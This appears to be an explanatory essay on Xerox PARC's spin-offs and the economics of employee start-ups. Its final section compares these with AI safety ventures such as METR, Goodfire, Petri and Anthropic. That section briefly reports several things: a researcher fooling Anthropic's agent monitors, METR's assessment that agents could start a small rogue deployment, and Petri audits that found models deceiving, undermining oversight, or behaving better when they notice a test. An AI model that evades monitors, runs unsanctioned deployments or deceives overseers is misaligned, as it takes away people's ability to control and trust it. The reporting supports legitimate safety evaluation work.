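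The interviews, unlike a correlation, provide a reason why Xerox's control might have done harm. Chesbrough's reason, a narrow search for uses near Xerox's business, fits what happened at Metaphor, although Xerox did not control that company. It fits Documentum less well, since Documentum sold to Xerox's customers through Xerox's salespeople. In Gompers and Lerner's much larger sample of venture investments, companies with corporate backers also did particularly well when their business was close to the backer's. Searching near the owner's business therefore does not seem to be a mistake in itself. It may cause trouble only when the owner prevents the company from looking elsewhere after the nearest market proves disappointing.

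A convincing test would need companies whose owners and managers were chosen for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. Xerox came close to providing one when it replaced XTV with XNE in 1996, apparently for internal political reasons and not because the available technology had become worse. A researcher could compare the companies Xerox formed shortly before the change with those it formed shortly after. However, each group would contain only a handful of companies, and the internet boom and collapse would have affected the later group more.

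### What the spin-offs were worth

Chesbrough's study is about how well the spin-offs did, but most people who tell the Xerox story care more about how much Xerox lost. Their usual evidence is a comparison of stock market values. By Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's figures for June 20, 2000, 3Com and Adobe were together worth about $32 billion, roughly 2.5 times Xerox's $13 billion.

Blaydon and Wainwright, two professors at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, give a much larger figure. They write that Xerox's spin-offs were together worth significantly more than Xerox in most years, and seven to ten times as much in 2000. They drew on the proceedings of an American trade association's November 2010 conference on corporate venture capital. They do not say which companies the total includes, where the prices came from or which day in 2000 the comparison applies to.

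Seven to ten times Xerox's value in June would be $91 billion to $130 billion. 3Com and Adobe account for $32 billion of this, so the other 33 companies would have had to be worth at least $59 billion together. SDL, the laser company in which Xerox had once invested, could account for much of that. In July 2000 JDS Uniphase, which made parts for optical networks, agreed to buy SDL for about $41 billion in its own shares, which soon lost most of their value. Adding the $41 billion brings the total to $73 billion, or 5.6 times Xerox's value in June.

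The choice of day could account for the rest. If Xerox's shares had lost half their value while the others stayed the same, the ratio would have risen from 5.6 to more than 11. The larger claim may therefore be correct for some part of 2000, but nobody can check it without a list of companies and a date. The 2.5 figure is safer because it comes with company names, prices and a date.

Comparisons at later dates depend heavily on Xerox's own fortunes. Xerox bought a large services business for $6.4 billion in a deal that took effect in 2010. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Xerox was worth $15 billion at the end of that year and $9.4 billion around the time it announced in January 2016 that it would split in two. If 3Com and Adobe had together been worth $32 billion on both dates, the ratio of their value to Xerox's would have risen from 2.1 to 3.4 because investors were disappointed in a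 services business that had nothing to do with PARC.

3Com had lost most of its value by 2010, when Hewlett-Packard bought it for about $2.7 billion, less than a sixth of its value ten years before. Since that purchase, Adobe has been the only one of the two companies left to compare with Xerox. Someone who first made the comparison in 2010 might have concluded that Xerox had been wise to let Ethernet go for $1,000 and foolish about PostScript, although neither decision had changed.

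Market value also differs from the size of a business. As eWeek noted when Xerox announced the split, the company took in about $20 billion a year, yet investors valued it at less than half that. A share price reflects the profits that buyers expect, and in June 2000 they expected much more from internet-related companies than from a company that sold copiers. Part of the gap in market value between Xerox and its spin-offs therefore came from differences in investors' expectations, some of which were wrong.

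### From market value to Xerox's loss

Even an accurate market value includes a good deal of value that Xerox never had. A company grows by reinvesting its profits, selling new shares and buying other businesses. If a company worth $10 billion issues $5 billion of new shares to buy a business worth $5 billion, its market value rises to $15 billion, but its original shareholders are no richer. 3Com had grown partly in this way. It bought the modem company U.S. Robotics in 1997 and acquired Palm, a maker of handheld computers, along with it. 3Com still owned most of Palm in June 2000, so a large part of its $17 billion market value came from a business that had not grown out of Ethernet.

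The remainder is Xerox's loss only if Xerox would have built the same companies. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom themselves doubt this. They think a business model like 3Com's was unlikely to develop inside Xerox, and they point out that Xerox's managers would have had little reason to promote SynOptics's equipment, which made IBM's networks faster but did little to sell Xerox's machines. They also say that PostScript might never have realized its value if Adobe had kept to its original plan.

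This makes the market values harder to use as evidence of Xerox's loss. The more the success of 3Com and Adobe depended on business models that Xerox would not have adopted, the less of the $32 billion Xerox could have earned by keeping the technology. Blaydon and Wainwright instead use a similar comparison to argue for letting technology leave. In their view, the spin-offs created significant value that would otherwise have gone unrealized inside Xerox.

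The two interpretations are compatible if one separates building a company from owning part of it. Xerox may have been right to let other people develop its technology and still have asked for too little in return. On that view, its loss was the value of the shares or royalties it could have negotiated.

Suppose Xerox had received 20 percent of both 3Com and Adobe when they started, and that each company later issued new shares four times, each time reducing the existing owners' stakes by a fifth. Xerox would have ended up with 20 percent × 0.8⁴, or about 8 percent, of each company. If it had kept these shares until June 2000, they would have been worth about $2.6 billion by this rough calculation.

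Keeping them that long would have been unusual. 3Com went public in 1984 and Adobe in 1986, and a shareholder could have sold at any time afterwards. Money received in 2000 is also worth less than the same amount in 1983, when Xerox badly needed cash for its copier business. If Xerox could have earned 15 percent a year on other investments, $2.6 billion in 2000 was worth about $240 million in 1983.

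| Measure | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All of 3Com and Adobe in June 2000 | $32 billion | Xerox would have built the same businesses |
| 8 percent of both in June 2000 | $2.6 billion | The founders would have agreed, and Xerox would not have sold early |
| The same shares, valued in 1983 | $240 million | Xerox could earn 15 percent a year elsewhere |
| Xerox's shares in Documentum in 1996 | At least $97 million | Xerox could sell at the price on the first day of trading |

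The first three rows cover the same two companies but differ by a factor of more than 100. The second and third depend on percentages chosen for illustration and would change with a different bargain. Metcalfe might well have refused to give up 20 percent, since he needed only patents from Xerox, and Xerox wanted other companies to adopt Ethernet. A royalty would have been easier to negotiate but would have brought in much less. A 2 percent royalty on SynOptics's 1992 revenue, for instance, would have been $7.8 million.

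A full account would also include failures such as LiveWorks and Metaphor. If Xerox had kept every company that left, it would have paid for those that failed and profited from those that succeeded. Letting Ethernet go also made Xerox's printers easier to connect to other companies' computers, a benefit that share prices don't measure.

Documentum is the only company in the table for which the amount does not depend on a hypothetical deal. Xerox's stake was worth at least $97 million at the end of Documentum's first day of trading, more than three times what Xerox had committed to all of XTV.

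Nevertheless, Blaydon and Wainwright observe that executives struggle to justify earning $1 million from the spin-off of a project that cost $50 million. The $50 million is gone whatever they decide, so $1 million is better than nothing, but accepting it draws attention to the loss. A very successful spin-off can be worse for them, because colleagues will ask who sold the technology and why the price was so low. Executives can avoid both kinds of scrutiny by closing the project quietly.

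Keeping some shares addresses the second complaint and costs the founders little. In June 2000, Xerox would have needed only about 0.6 percent of 3Com to match the value of its stake in Documentum.

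## What large samples of employee start-ups show

Xerox's 35 spin-offs cannot show whether other companies lose inventors for the same reasons. Economists have since studied thousands of employee start-ups, companies that people start or help start after leaving an established firm. Most of these studies include start-ups whether or not those people took a technology with them, so they cover a broader group than Chesbrough's spin-offs.

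### The Fairchild view and the Xerox view

*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) compares two explanations of where founders come from. In the paper's "Xerox view", employees start companies because a large, bureaucratic employer will not fund their ideas. In its "Fairchild view", employees learn how to start a business by working at young companies, where they also meet investors, suppliers and customers.

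Eight engineers left Shockley Semiconductor to start Fairchild Semiconductor with $1.5 million from the venture capitalist Arthur Rock. Between 1957 and 1976, at least 23 of the 67 companies that entered the semiconductor industry had a founder who had worked at Fairchild. Young companies may attract future founders as well as train them, because people who enjoy risk may choose to work there.

A company may fit the Xerox view because it cannot judge or adapt to a new technology, or because it sensibly focuses on its main business. Evidence for the view would therefore not show whether the refusals were mistakes.

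Gompers and colleagues used a commercial database of 15,297 founders and early executives of 5,112 start-ups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1999. About 45 percent of the founders whose previous employer was known came from public companies. IBM produced the most founding teams, with 70, followed by AT&T with 60 and Sun Microsystems with 55. Xerox was a major source of founders but not an exceptional one, with 29 teams, the same number as the medical products company Baxter. The database leaves out start-ups whose early money came only from a corporate parent, as it did for Xerox's XNE companies.

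For their main comparison, they took 1,370 public companies with at least one patent in computing, communications, drugs or medicine. Of these, 515 had produced at least one venture-backed start-up. The estimates below compare companies with similar assets, patents, profitability and age:

| Characteristic of the parent company | Estimated increase in start-ups | Chance of at least one start-up with this characteristic | Chance without it |
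|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in Silicon Valley | 38% | 51% | 35% |
| Headquarters in Massachusetts | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Once venture-backed itself | 23% | 53% | 33% |
| Only one line of business | 19% | 52% | 43% |

The percentages in the second column understate the difference for a typical company because Gompers and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the number of start-ups, which let them keep companies with no start-ups in the sample. Their coefficient for Silicon Valley means that a company that would otherwise produce 0.62 start-ups, roughly the average, would produce about 1.36 there, more than twice as many. A company that would otherwise produce 50 would produce about 73.

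These results favor the Fairchild view. Employees in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts had more investors and experienced founders nearby, and employees of a company that had once raised venture capital could learn from colleagues who had done it. Diversified companies produced fewer start-ups than focused ones, though they should have produced more if bureaucracy drove founders out. The rate should also have risen with size, but companies with 100 or fewer employees produced 32.7 start-ups a year per million employees, compared with 4.7 for companies with 1,001 to 10,000 and 4.9 for those with more than 100,000.

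The evidence that employees learn from a venture-backed employer is weaker than the evidence for location. Among the 515 companies with at least one start-up, those that had once been venture-backed produced hardly any more start-ups than the rest, while Silicon Valley companies still produced about 31 percent more. The evidence for location also has a weakness, because the sample includes only start-ups that venture capitalists chose to fund. If they preferred to invest close to home, Silicon Valley companies would seem to produce more founders even if employees elsewhere were just as likely to start businesses but funded them in other ways.

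Parent companies also produced slightly more start-ups when their growth slowed. When a company moved from the slower-growing quarter of the sample to the faster-growing quarter, its expected number of start-ups fell by 4.6 percent. Gompers and colleagues suggest that employees stay at a fast-growing company because they expect to do well there. Layoffs seem an unlikely explanation, since the clearest difference was a lower rate of start-ups at the fastest-growing companies, not a higher rate at those doing worst.

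### Which ideas leave

Gompers and colleagues also measured how close the start-ups were to their parents' businesses. They scored each pair by the share of the parent's patents that fell in the main patent classes of the start-up's industry, giving more weight to the most common classes. In wireless equipment, for example, electric communication has a weight of 59.7 percent and measuring and testing 14.9 percent. A parent with 20 patents, five in electric communication and two in measuring and testing, would score (5 × 59.7 + 2 × 14.9) / 20, or 16.4 percent. The average score was 27 percent.

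Scores were about 5 percentage points lower for parents in Silicon Valley and 8 points lower for those in Massachusetts, so companies elsewhere tended to lose ideas closer to their own business. The Xerox view predicts the reverse, since a company that cannot judge unfamiliar ideas, or doesn't want them, should be especially likely to lose them. In an earlier draft, Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein (2003) suggested that the companies elsewhere fail to take opportunities within their main business, perhaps because they fear harming existing products.

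Start-ups from larger parents were less related to their parents, as the Xerox view would predict. Gompers and colleagues consider this result mostly mechanical, presumably because a large company's patents are spread over more fields. The measure also covers only 21 industries in which start-ups often patent, and it leaves out business software, which was Documentum's market.

These findings damage the Xerox view more than they damage Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation. Gompers and colleagues treat a diversified company as the typical bureaucracy, but a dominant logic should be strongest in a company that has succeeded in a single business, as Xerox had with copiers. The filtering argument could therefore explain why focused companies produced more start-ups. Gompers and colleagues suggest that venture capitalists teach young companies to concentrate on one business, which may make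 these companies more likely to reject ideas outside it. If so, a company like Fairchild also filters ideas, and its employees find it easier to leave.

Xerox is also an imperfect example of the Xerox view. Gompers and colleagues used each company's headquarters as its location, so they counted Xerox as an East Coast company, although the founders of 3Com and Adobe had worked in Palo Alto. Xerox's refusal may have given the founders a reason to leave, while they found investors and customers in Silicon Valley.

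Both kinds of departure occur. Companies with more than 10,000 employees produced 92 percent of the start-ups that came from public companies, because they employed most of the people. The Fairchild view better explains why one company produces more start-ups than another of similar size.

Gompers and colleagues left the question of how well the start-ups performed for later research. Their database also contains no comparison of the start-ups' business models with those of their parent companies, so the study can't show whether a new business model causes success.

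### Do inventors search more widely after leaving?

If a successful company narrows what its people consider, they should explore more once they leave. Cirillo, Valentini and Brusoni tested this with Xerox's inventors in *Cool Again! Spin-Outs and the Rejuvenation of Old-Timers* (2011). They relied on James March's 1991 theory that members of an organization gradually adopt its shared beliefs and so have less to teach it. Such beliefs resemble a dominant logic, but among inventors instead of senior managers.

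Cirillo and colleagues followed 136 inventors who had patents at Xerox and later at a corporate spin-out, which they define as a company that the parent deliberately creates. They compared these inventors with 226 people who had shared patents with them but stayed at Xerox. They measured exploration by counting an inventor's patent claims each year in patent classes that were new to that inventor. Claims are the numbered statements in a patent that define what is new about the invention.

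Inventors who moved averaged 1.6 claims a year before the spin-out and 3.12 afterwards. The average for those who stayed fell from 1.27 to 1.08, so the movers gained about 1.7 claims a year relative to those who stayed. A separate estimate, which matched each mover with three similar inventors who stayed, gave 1.75, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.3.

Inventors who had spent at least five years at Xerox explored more after moving, while newer ones showed no clear change. This fits March's theory, since people who have been at a company longest should have the most to unlearn. But when Cirillo and colleagues set the dividing line at ten years, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

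They also found that inventors cited Xerox's patents less after leaving the company. Inventors who changed location within Xerox also explored more, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for moves to spin-outs. Both findings suggest that leaving Xerox mattered, not just having new colleagues.

However, their sample has little in common with start-ups such as 3Com and Adobe. Of the 136 inventors, 106 moved when Xerox made PARC a separate company in 2002. They kept working in the same laboratory, which Xerox still owned. None of the others came from 3Com, SynOptics or Documentum. The result therefore depends heavily on what happened at PARC after 2002, when its researchers may have explored new fields because they had to find other customers. Cirillo and colleagues also acknowledge that a company usually creates a spin-out to enter a new market, so some of the exploration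 may have been the reason for the move. They tried to reduce this problem by leaving out patents from each spin-out's first year.

The version published in 2014, *The Rejuvenation of Inventors Through Corporate Spinouts*, expanded the sample to 431 inventors. It again found that those who moved explored more and relied less on Xerox's knowledge, and that long-serving inventors benefited most.

*The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Firm Founding on Innovation* (Ewens and Fons-Rosen, 2013) found a different pattern in ordinary start-ups. It compared more than 1,110 founders with co-inventors who had stayed at the previous employer. The founders cited their own earlier work less and produced better patents, but in fewer classes. According to Smith School of Business's *When Inventors Quit their Jobs to Found a Startup, Innovation Takes Off*, founders patented 20 percent more often than matched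 coworkers but were no more likely to enter new patent classes.

Both results may be right. A researcher at PARC could explore several fields on a salary, while the founder of a start-up has to finish one product before the money runs out, so freedom from a parent company does not necessarily lead to a wider technical search. Patents also do not show how widely founders searched for customers or ways of charging them. Adobe's change from selling publishing systems to licensing software might not appear in patent data at all.

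### Leaving after a disagreement

The economist Steven Klepper and his co-author Peter Thompson argued that people often leave because they disagree with their employer about what the company should do. This explanation does not require the employer to be bureaucratic or to have taught its employees entrepreneurship. In *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), they found that disagreements often played a central part in case histories, although existing theories had ignored them.

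This differs from a reasoned refusal that both sides accept. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project costs $10 million and will bring in $80 million if it succeeds. It is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. A manager who puts the chance at 10 percent will refuse, while an engineer who puts it at 30 percent will want to start a company. Both understand the proposal, and they would make the same decision if they agreed on the odds.

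Klepper and Thompson point out that such a disagreement is hard to explain in theory, because rational people who talk to each other should reach the same estimate. A dominant logic could explain the disagreement, since it may lead managers to keep underestimating an unfamiliar proposal however long the engineer argues. But the engineer may equally be too optimistic, and the disagreement alone does not show who is wrong.

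This describes the departures of Adobe's and Metaphor's founders quite well. Metaphor's founders were probably right that the Star needed its own salespeople, but their company still lost money for its investors.

Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, developed the idea into a formal theory and compared it with what was known about which firms produce start-ups and when. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, tested a related theory on every company that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. Using the companies' origins, locations and years of production, he traced the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early firms there. Because his data included companies that failed, he avoided the main weakness of comparing six chosen cases. But records of entry and survival can't show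 what each founder and employer disagreed about.

Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, note that many founders left to continue with an old technology that their employer was abandoning. In their model, a team of managers considers switching to a technology of unknown value, and those who disagree strongly enough with the others may leave. Employers open to new technology can therefore produce start-ups too, so employees' departures do not show that a company was resisting change.

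### Strong parents and strong start-ups

*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) provides the most extensive recent evidence on how parent companies affect employee start-ups' performance. It covers 63,561 American companies that first applied for a patent between 1981 and 1999. Baslandze and Vardishvili classified 18,012 of these, or 28 percent, as employee start-ups because an inventor on one of the company's earliest patents had recently patented at another firm. They tested this method on 25 disk-drive companies that an earlier study had identified from industry reports as employee start-ups, and it identified 21 of them.

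The employee start-ups filed 54 percent more patents over their lifetimes than other new companies of the same age, in the same state and the same field. Their risk of exit, defined here as ceasing to patent, was 33 percent lower. After 15 years, about 36 percent of them were still active, compared with 20 percent of the others. Some of this advantage may come from the inventors themselves rather than from anything they learned from their employers. Every employee start-up, by definition, had an inventor with an earlier patent, and such a person may be more skilled or more inclined to patent.

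Comparisons among the employee start-ups avoid part of this problem. Start-ups from technologically stronger parent firms did better, even when Baslandze and Vardishvili compared parents with similar numbers of recent patents. The quality of the parent's patents mattered much more than the quantity. Employees may learn more at leading firms, or those firms may hire better people. Either explanation would fit PARC, whose researchers were among the best in their field before they started any companies.

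Parent companies also became less innovative for a time after inventors left to form start-ups, according to Baslandze and Vardishvili, who compared them with firms whose inventors moved to other established companies. In their model of the economy, fitted to these data, a parent's rate of innovation falls by about 13 percentage points when an inventor leaves and recovers over roughly five years. A company that refuses an invention may therefore lose some of its later innovation as well as the invention itself. The comparisons of Xerox's market value with 3Com's and Adobe's do not measure that further loss.

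The same model attributes 37 percent of productivity growth to employee start-ups. Preventing them altogether would reduce growth by 0.33 percentage points, even after allowing for the benefit to parent companies. But in this model each new company starts with a permanent level of innovative ability, which is more likely to be high when the parent has a larger technological lead. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom put more weight on what founders discover later. If a company's prospects were fixed when it started, Adobe would have done about as well with its original plan. The patent data don't show which companies changed their plans, so they don't settle the question.

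### The missing evidence on business models

The filtering argument's claim that research at established companies leads to start-ups elsewhere is well supported. *Entrepreneurial Spillovers*, which compares the same company in periods of higher and lower research spending, found that doubling the spending predicts an 8.4 percent increase in departures to start new businesses. It found no increase in moves to other established companies. More research presumably produces more ideas that the employer does not use, although it may also give employees skills that help them start a company.

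The claim that companies refuse good ideas because they don't fit the business model has only indirect support. Klepper and Thompson's case histories show that employees often leave after a disagreement, but the large data sets do not record which proposals managers refused or why. Gompers and colleagues' results on location and relatedness suggest that refusal is at most part of why employees leave to start companies, since the opportunity to leave also matters.

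The samples don't test the claim that founders succeed because they find a different business model. Baslandze and Vardishvili show that employee start-ups do better on average, but experienced inventors and strong parent companies could explain this. Testing the claim properly would require the original business plans of several hundred start-ups, including failed ones, and a record of what each company sold a few years later and how it charged for it.

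## AI safety methods that changed organizations, and some that did not

Researchers have also left AI developers, the companies that train and sell large AI models, to continue their work elsewhere. Some took with them a safety method, a technique for testing, understanding or improving how safely an AI system behaves. Three methods have enough of a public record to compare with Xerox: tests for dangerous capabilities, the study of models' internal workings, and an auditing tool called Petri. In a fourth case, former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes money in much the same way as OpenAI.

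The oldest of these four organizations dates from 2021, whereas 3Com and Adobe had been in business for about twenty years when Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compared them with Xerox.

### METR and tests for dangerous capabilities

METR, pronounced "meter," is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, started it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran. Christiano advised the project, but it had little to do with the center's other work.

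METR mainly tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks step by step. It gives an agent a computer and a goal and sees how far it gets, whereas a written exam tests what a model knows, such as how hackers break into a server. To compare agents, METR measures how long skilled people need for each task and estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If an agent completed 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 10 percent of day-long tasks, its score would be one hour. METR's best-known early result was that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, a roughly 1,200-fold increase.

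At first the team did not know what kind of organization it would become. On an early version of its website, METR wrote that it was unsure whether it would set safety standards and that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. In September 2023 the team announced it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit under its present name. METR called its time at ARC an "incubation period," so the separation seems to have been friendly. ARC had no product line, so the team could not have left because its tests did not fit one.

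Donors fund most of METR's work. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding program at TED that also supported tests of AI misuse at the research institute RAND. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR said it would use the money to develop its tests of agents and help companies and governments run them. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

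METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a large amount of free use of their models. This is still a form of support, since METR would otherwise have to pay for it or run fewer tests. In an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR would take donations from developers' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

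METR has found hiring harder than raising money. Barnes has said that the pay AI companies offer limits whom METR can recruit. METR is a nonprofit, so it cannot offer engineers shares that might make them rich, as the companies that left Xerox could.

Developers do use METR's work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how they used those models. METR drew on six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and reports of past incidents, some of which the companies had shared privately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that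 they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

For the same report, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But an AI agent would have had to plan in text that the monitors could also read, and METR judged that they would have caught it almost immediately. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar test that it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had carried out at OpenAI.

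The monitoring software itself has stayed with the developers, and probably has to, because it must watch a company's own agents while they work. An outside organization can test it and report its weaknesses, but only the developer can fix them.

METR has since gained more access to Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also reports.

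With this access, METR found in a review published on November 5, 2026, that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this progress. Outside readers therefore learned METR's estimate of the speed but could not check one of the main reasons for expecting it to continue or stop.

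This kind of work also takes a lot of people. If METR placed six people at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, it would need 24 of the 25 technical staff its website lists besides its leadership.

### Goodfire and interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number will mean. A single number may help represent many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little.

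One way around this is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a much larger set. If *x* is the original list, *x̂* the version rebuilt from the features and *fᵢ* the strength of feature *i*, a common form of the training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term is large when the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second is large when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents. They can also strengthen or weaken the feature and check whether the model's answers change as expected. A safety researcher might look for a feature that is active when a model deceives someone, while a business might look for the cause of a recurring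 mistake.

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, says that members of its team helped develop sparse autoencoders for this purpose and that its staff includes founding members of the interpretability groups at DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, helped found the DeepMind group. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community that helps technologists decide what to work on next. He wanted to make interpretability useful by starting a company.

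McGrath apparently left before he had settled on a product. In this he was more like the founders who worked out their business model after leaving Xerox than like Documentum's founders, who designed their product before forming the company. It is unclear whether he first proposed a product to DeepMind, so his departure does not show that the laboratory refused one. His two co-founders came from business software. Goodfire says Eric Ho had started RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and Dan Balsam had been RippleMatch's founding engineer.

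Goodfire's main product is Ember, a set of tools for finding errors and biases in existing AI models and understanding what their answers depend on. Investors have paid for much of its development. Goodfire began with $7 million and raised another $50 million less than a year after its founding. The company named Anthropic, but not Google, among the investors in the second round. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

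The valuation reflects investors' expectations and does not measure what customers pay. Anthropic may have invested for the financial return or to stay close to the research, so its investment does not show that it uses Ember.

Goodfire also depends on other companies for access to models. Interpretability requires the numbers inside a model, but someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. An outside company must therefore study models whose developers have published those numbers or get a developer's permission. DeepMind's researchers could study their employer's models. In Teece's terms, access to the most advanced models is a complementary asset, and McGrath gave it up when he left DeepMind.

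Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its investors' profits against a public purpose. A press release on Venture Capital Access Online gives the company's mission as building safe and powerful AI by understanding how it works. Its customers may care more about fixing mistakes in their own products than about rare but dangerous behavior. The same tools may help with both, but a company that needs revenue will probably put more effort into the problems customers pay it to solve.

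### Petri, the tool Anthropic gave away

Petri automatically puts an AI model in many different situations and checks for bad behavior, a job that researchers used to do by hand. It began in a research program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025.

A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and one AI model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test. The auditor can play a user over several messages and invent the results when the model under test tries to use a tool, such as an email program. A third model, the judge, reads the whole exchange and scores it for behavior such as deception, flattery or helping with a harmful request.

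In the first study, Anthropic's researchers tested 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic reported that the tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Running each instruction once on each model takes 1,554 conversations. A person who needed an hour to conduct and score each one would work full-time for about 39 weeks. Anthropic says a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behavior with only minutes of work.

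The automation has weaknesses too. The judge is an AI model and can misread a conversation. The model under test may also notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than it would with real users. Petri 3.0, the latest version, has an add-on called Dish that addresses the second problem by testing the model with the instructions and supporting software it has in normal use. Outside testers may need the developer's help with this, because developers do not always publish them.

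In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of its AI testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on other tools for evaluating AI models. Mitchell (2026) reported the change on May 8 in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to remain independent of any AI developer so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. It did not say who would pay for the work, or that any of its researchers would move to Meridian. In the same announcement, it still described Bloom, a related tool that examines one chosen behavior in depth, as its own.

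Anthropic kept using Petri after the transfer and has included it in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions that the tool was also used in a collaboration between Anthropic and OpenAI.

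Anthropic gave up control of a test it invented so that others would adopt it, as Xerox did with Ethernet when it published the specification. Anthropic wants its competitors and governments to trust the test, and they might not if the company could change the scoring whenever a Claude model did badly.

The handover only partly deals with that concern. Meridian now maintains the tool, but a developer that tests its own model still chooses the situations and decides which results to publish.

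### Anthropic, a departure that kept a similar business model

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The usual account is that they left because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. If so, that disagreement led them to start a company that trains the same kind of model as OpenAI and sells it in much the same way.

CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of its models. Anthropic measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also sells monthly subscriptions. OpenAI charges in both ways.

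Charging by the token works much like the meter on the Model 914 copier, since a new customer can start with a small bill and the seller earns more as use increases.

Anthropic has grown extraordinarily fast. CNA gives these figures from the documents the company filed in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
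| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |

Revenue was $41 million in 2023. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

The most recent figure comes from a Securities and Exchange Commission filing in which Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate is what a company would take in over a year if it kept earning at its recent pace. If Anthropic based the figure on October alone, it earned about $6.75 billion that month, compared with an average of $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic also warned in the filing that growth may slow sharply,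 according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

It is harder to say how profitable the business is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, more than a hundred times the operating loss. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* explains that most of this came from a rise in the value of bonds that their owners can exchange for Anthropic shares. Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it had not spent the money.

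Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. It has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The total equals about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. CNA adds that Anthropic cannot cancel many parts of its computing agreements, or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. If customers' spending stopped growing, the company could be in trouble despite its present revenue.

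So far, though, Anthropic has done far better than Metaphor, whose founders also left over a disagreement and kept much of their former employer's business model. This counts against the simple idea that a departing team needs a new way to make money. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom could reply that Anthropic's founders, unlike Metaphor's, did not bring decades of habit, because OpenAI had only begun selling access to its language models in 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still learning what customers would pay for.

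The two business models also differ. CNA attributes much of Anthropic's success to its early focus on training models to write computer code, which attracted business customers. OpenAI became famous for a chatbot offered to everyone. In terms of Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's six functions, Anthropic kept a similar product and pricing but emphasized one group of customers more. It is impossible to tell how much this choice contributed, because demand for AI models was growing so quickly that both companies might have done well anyway.

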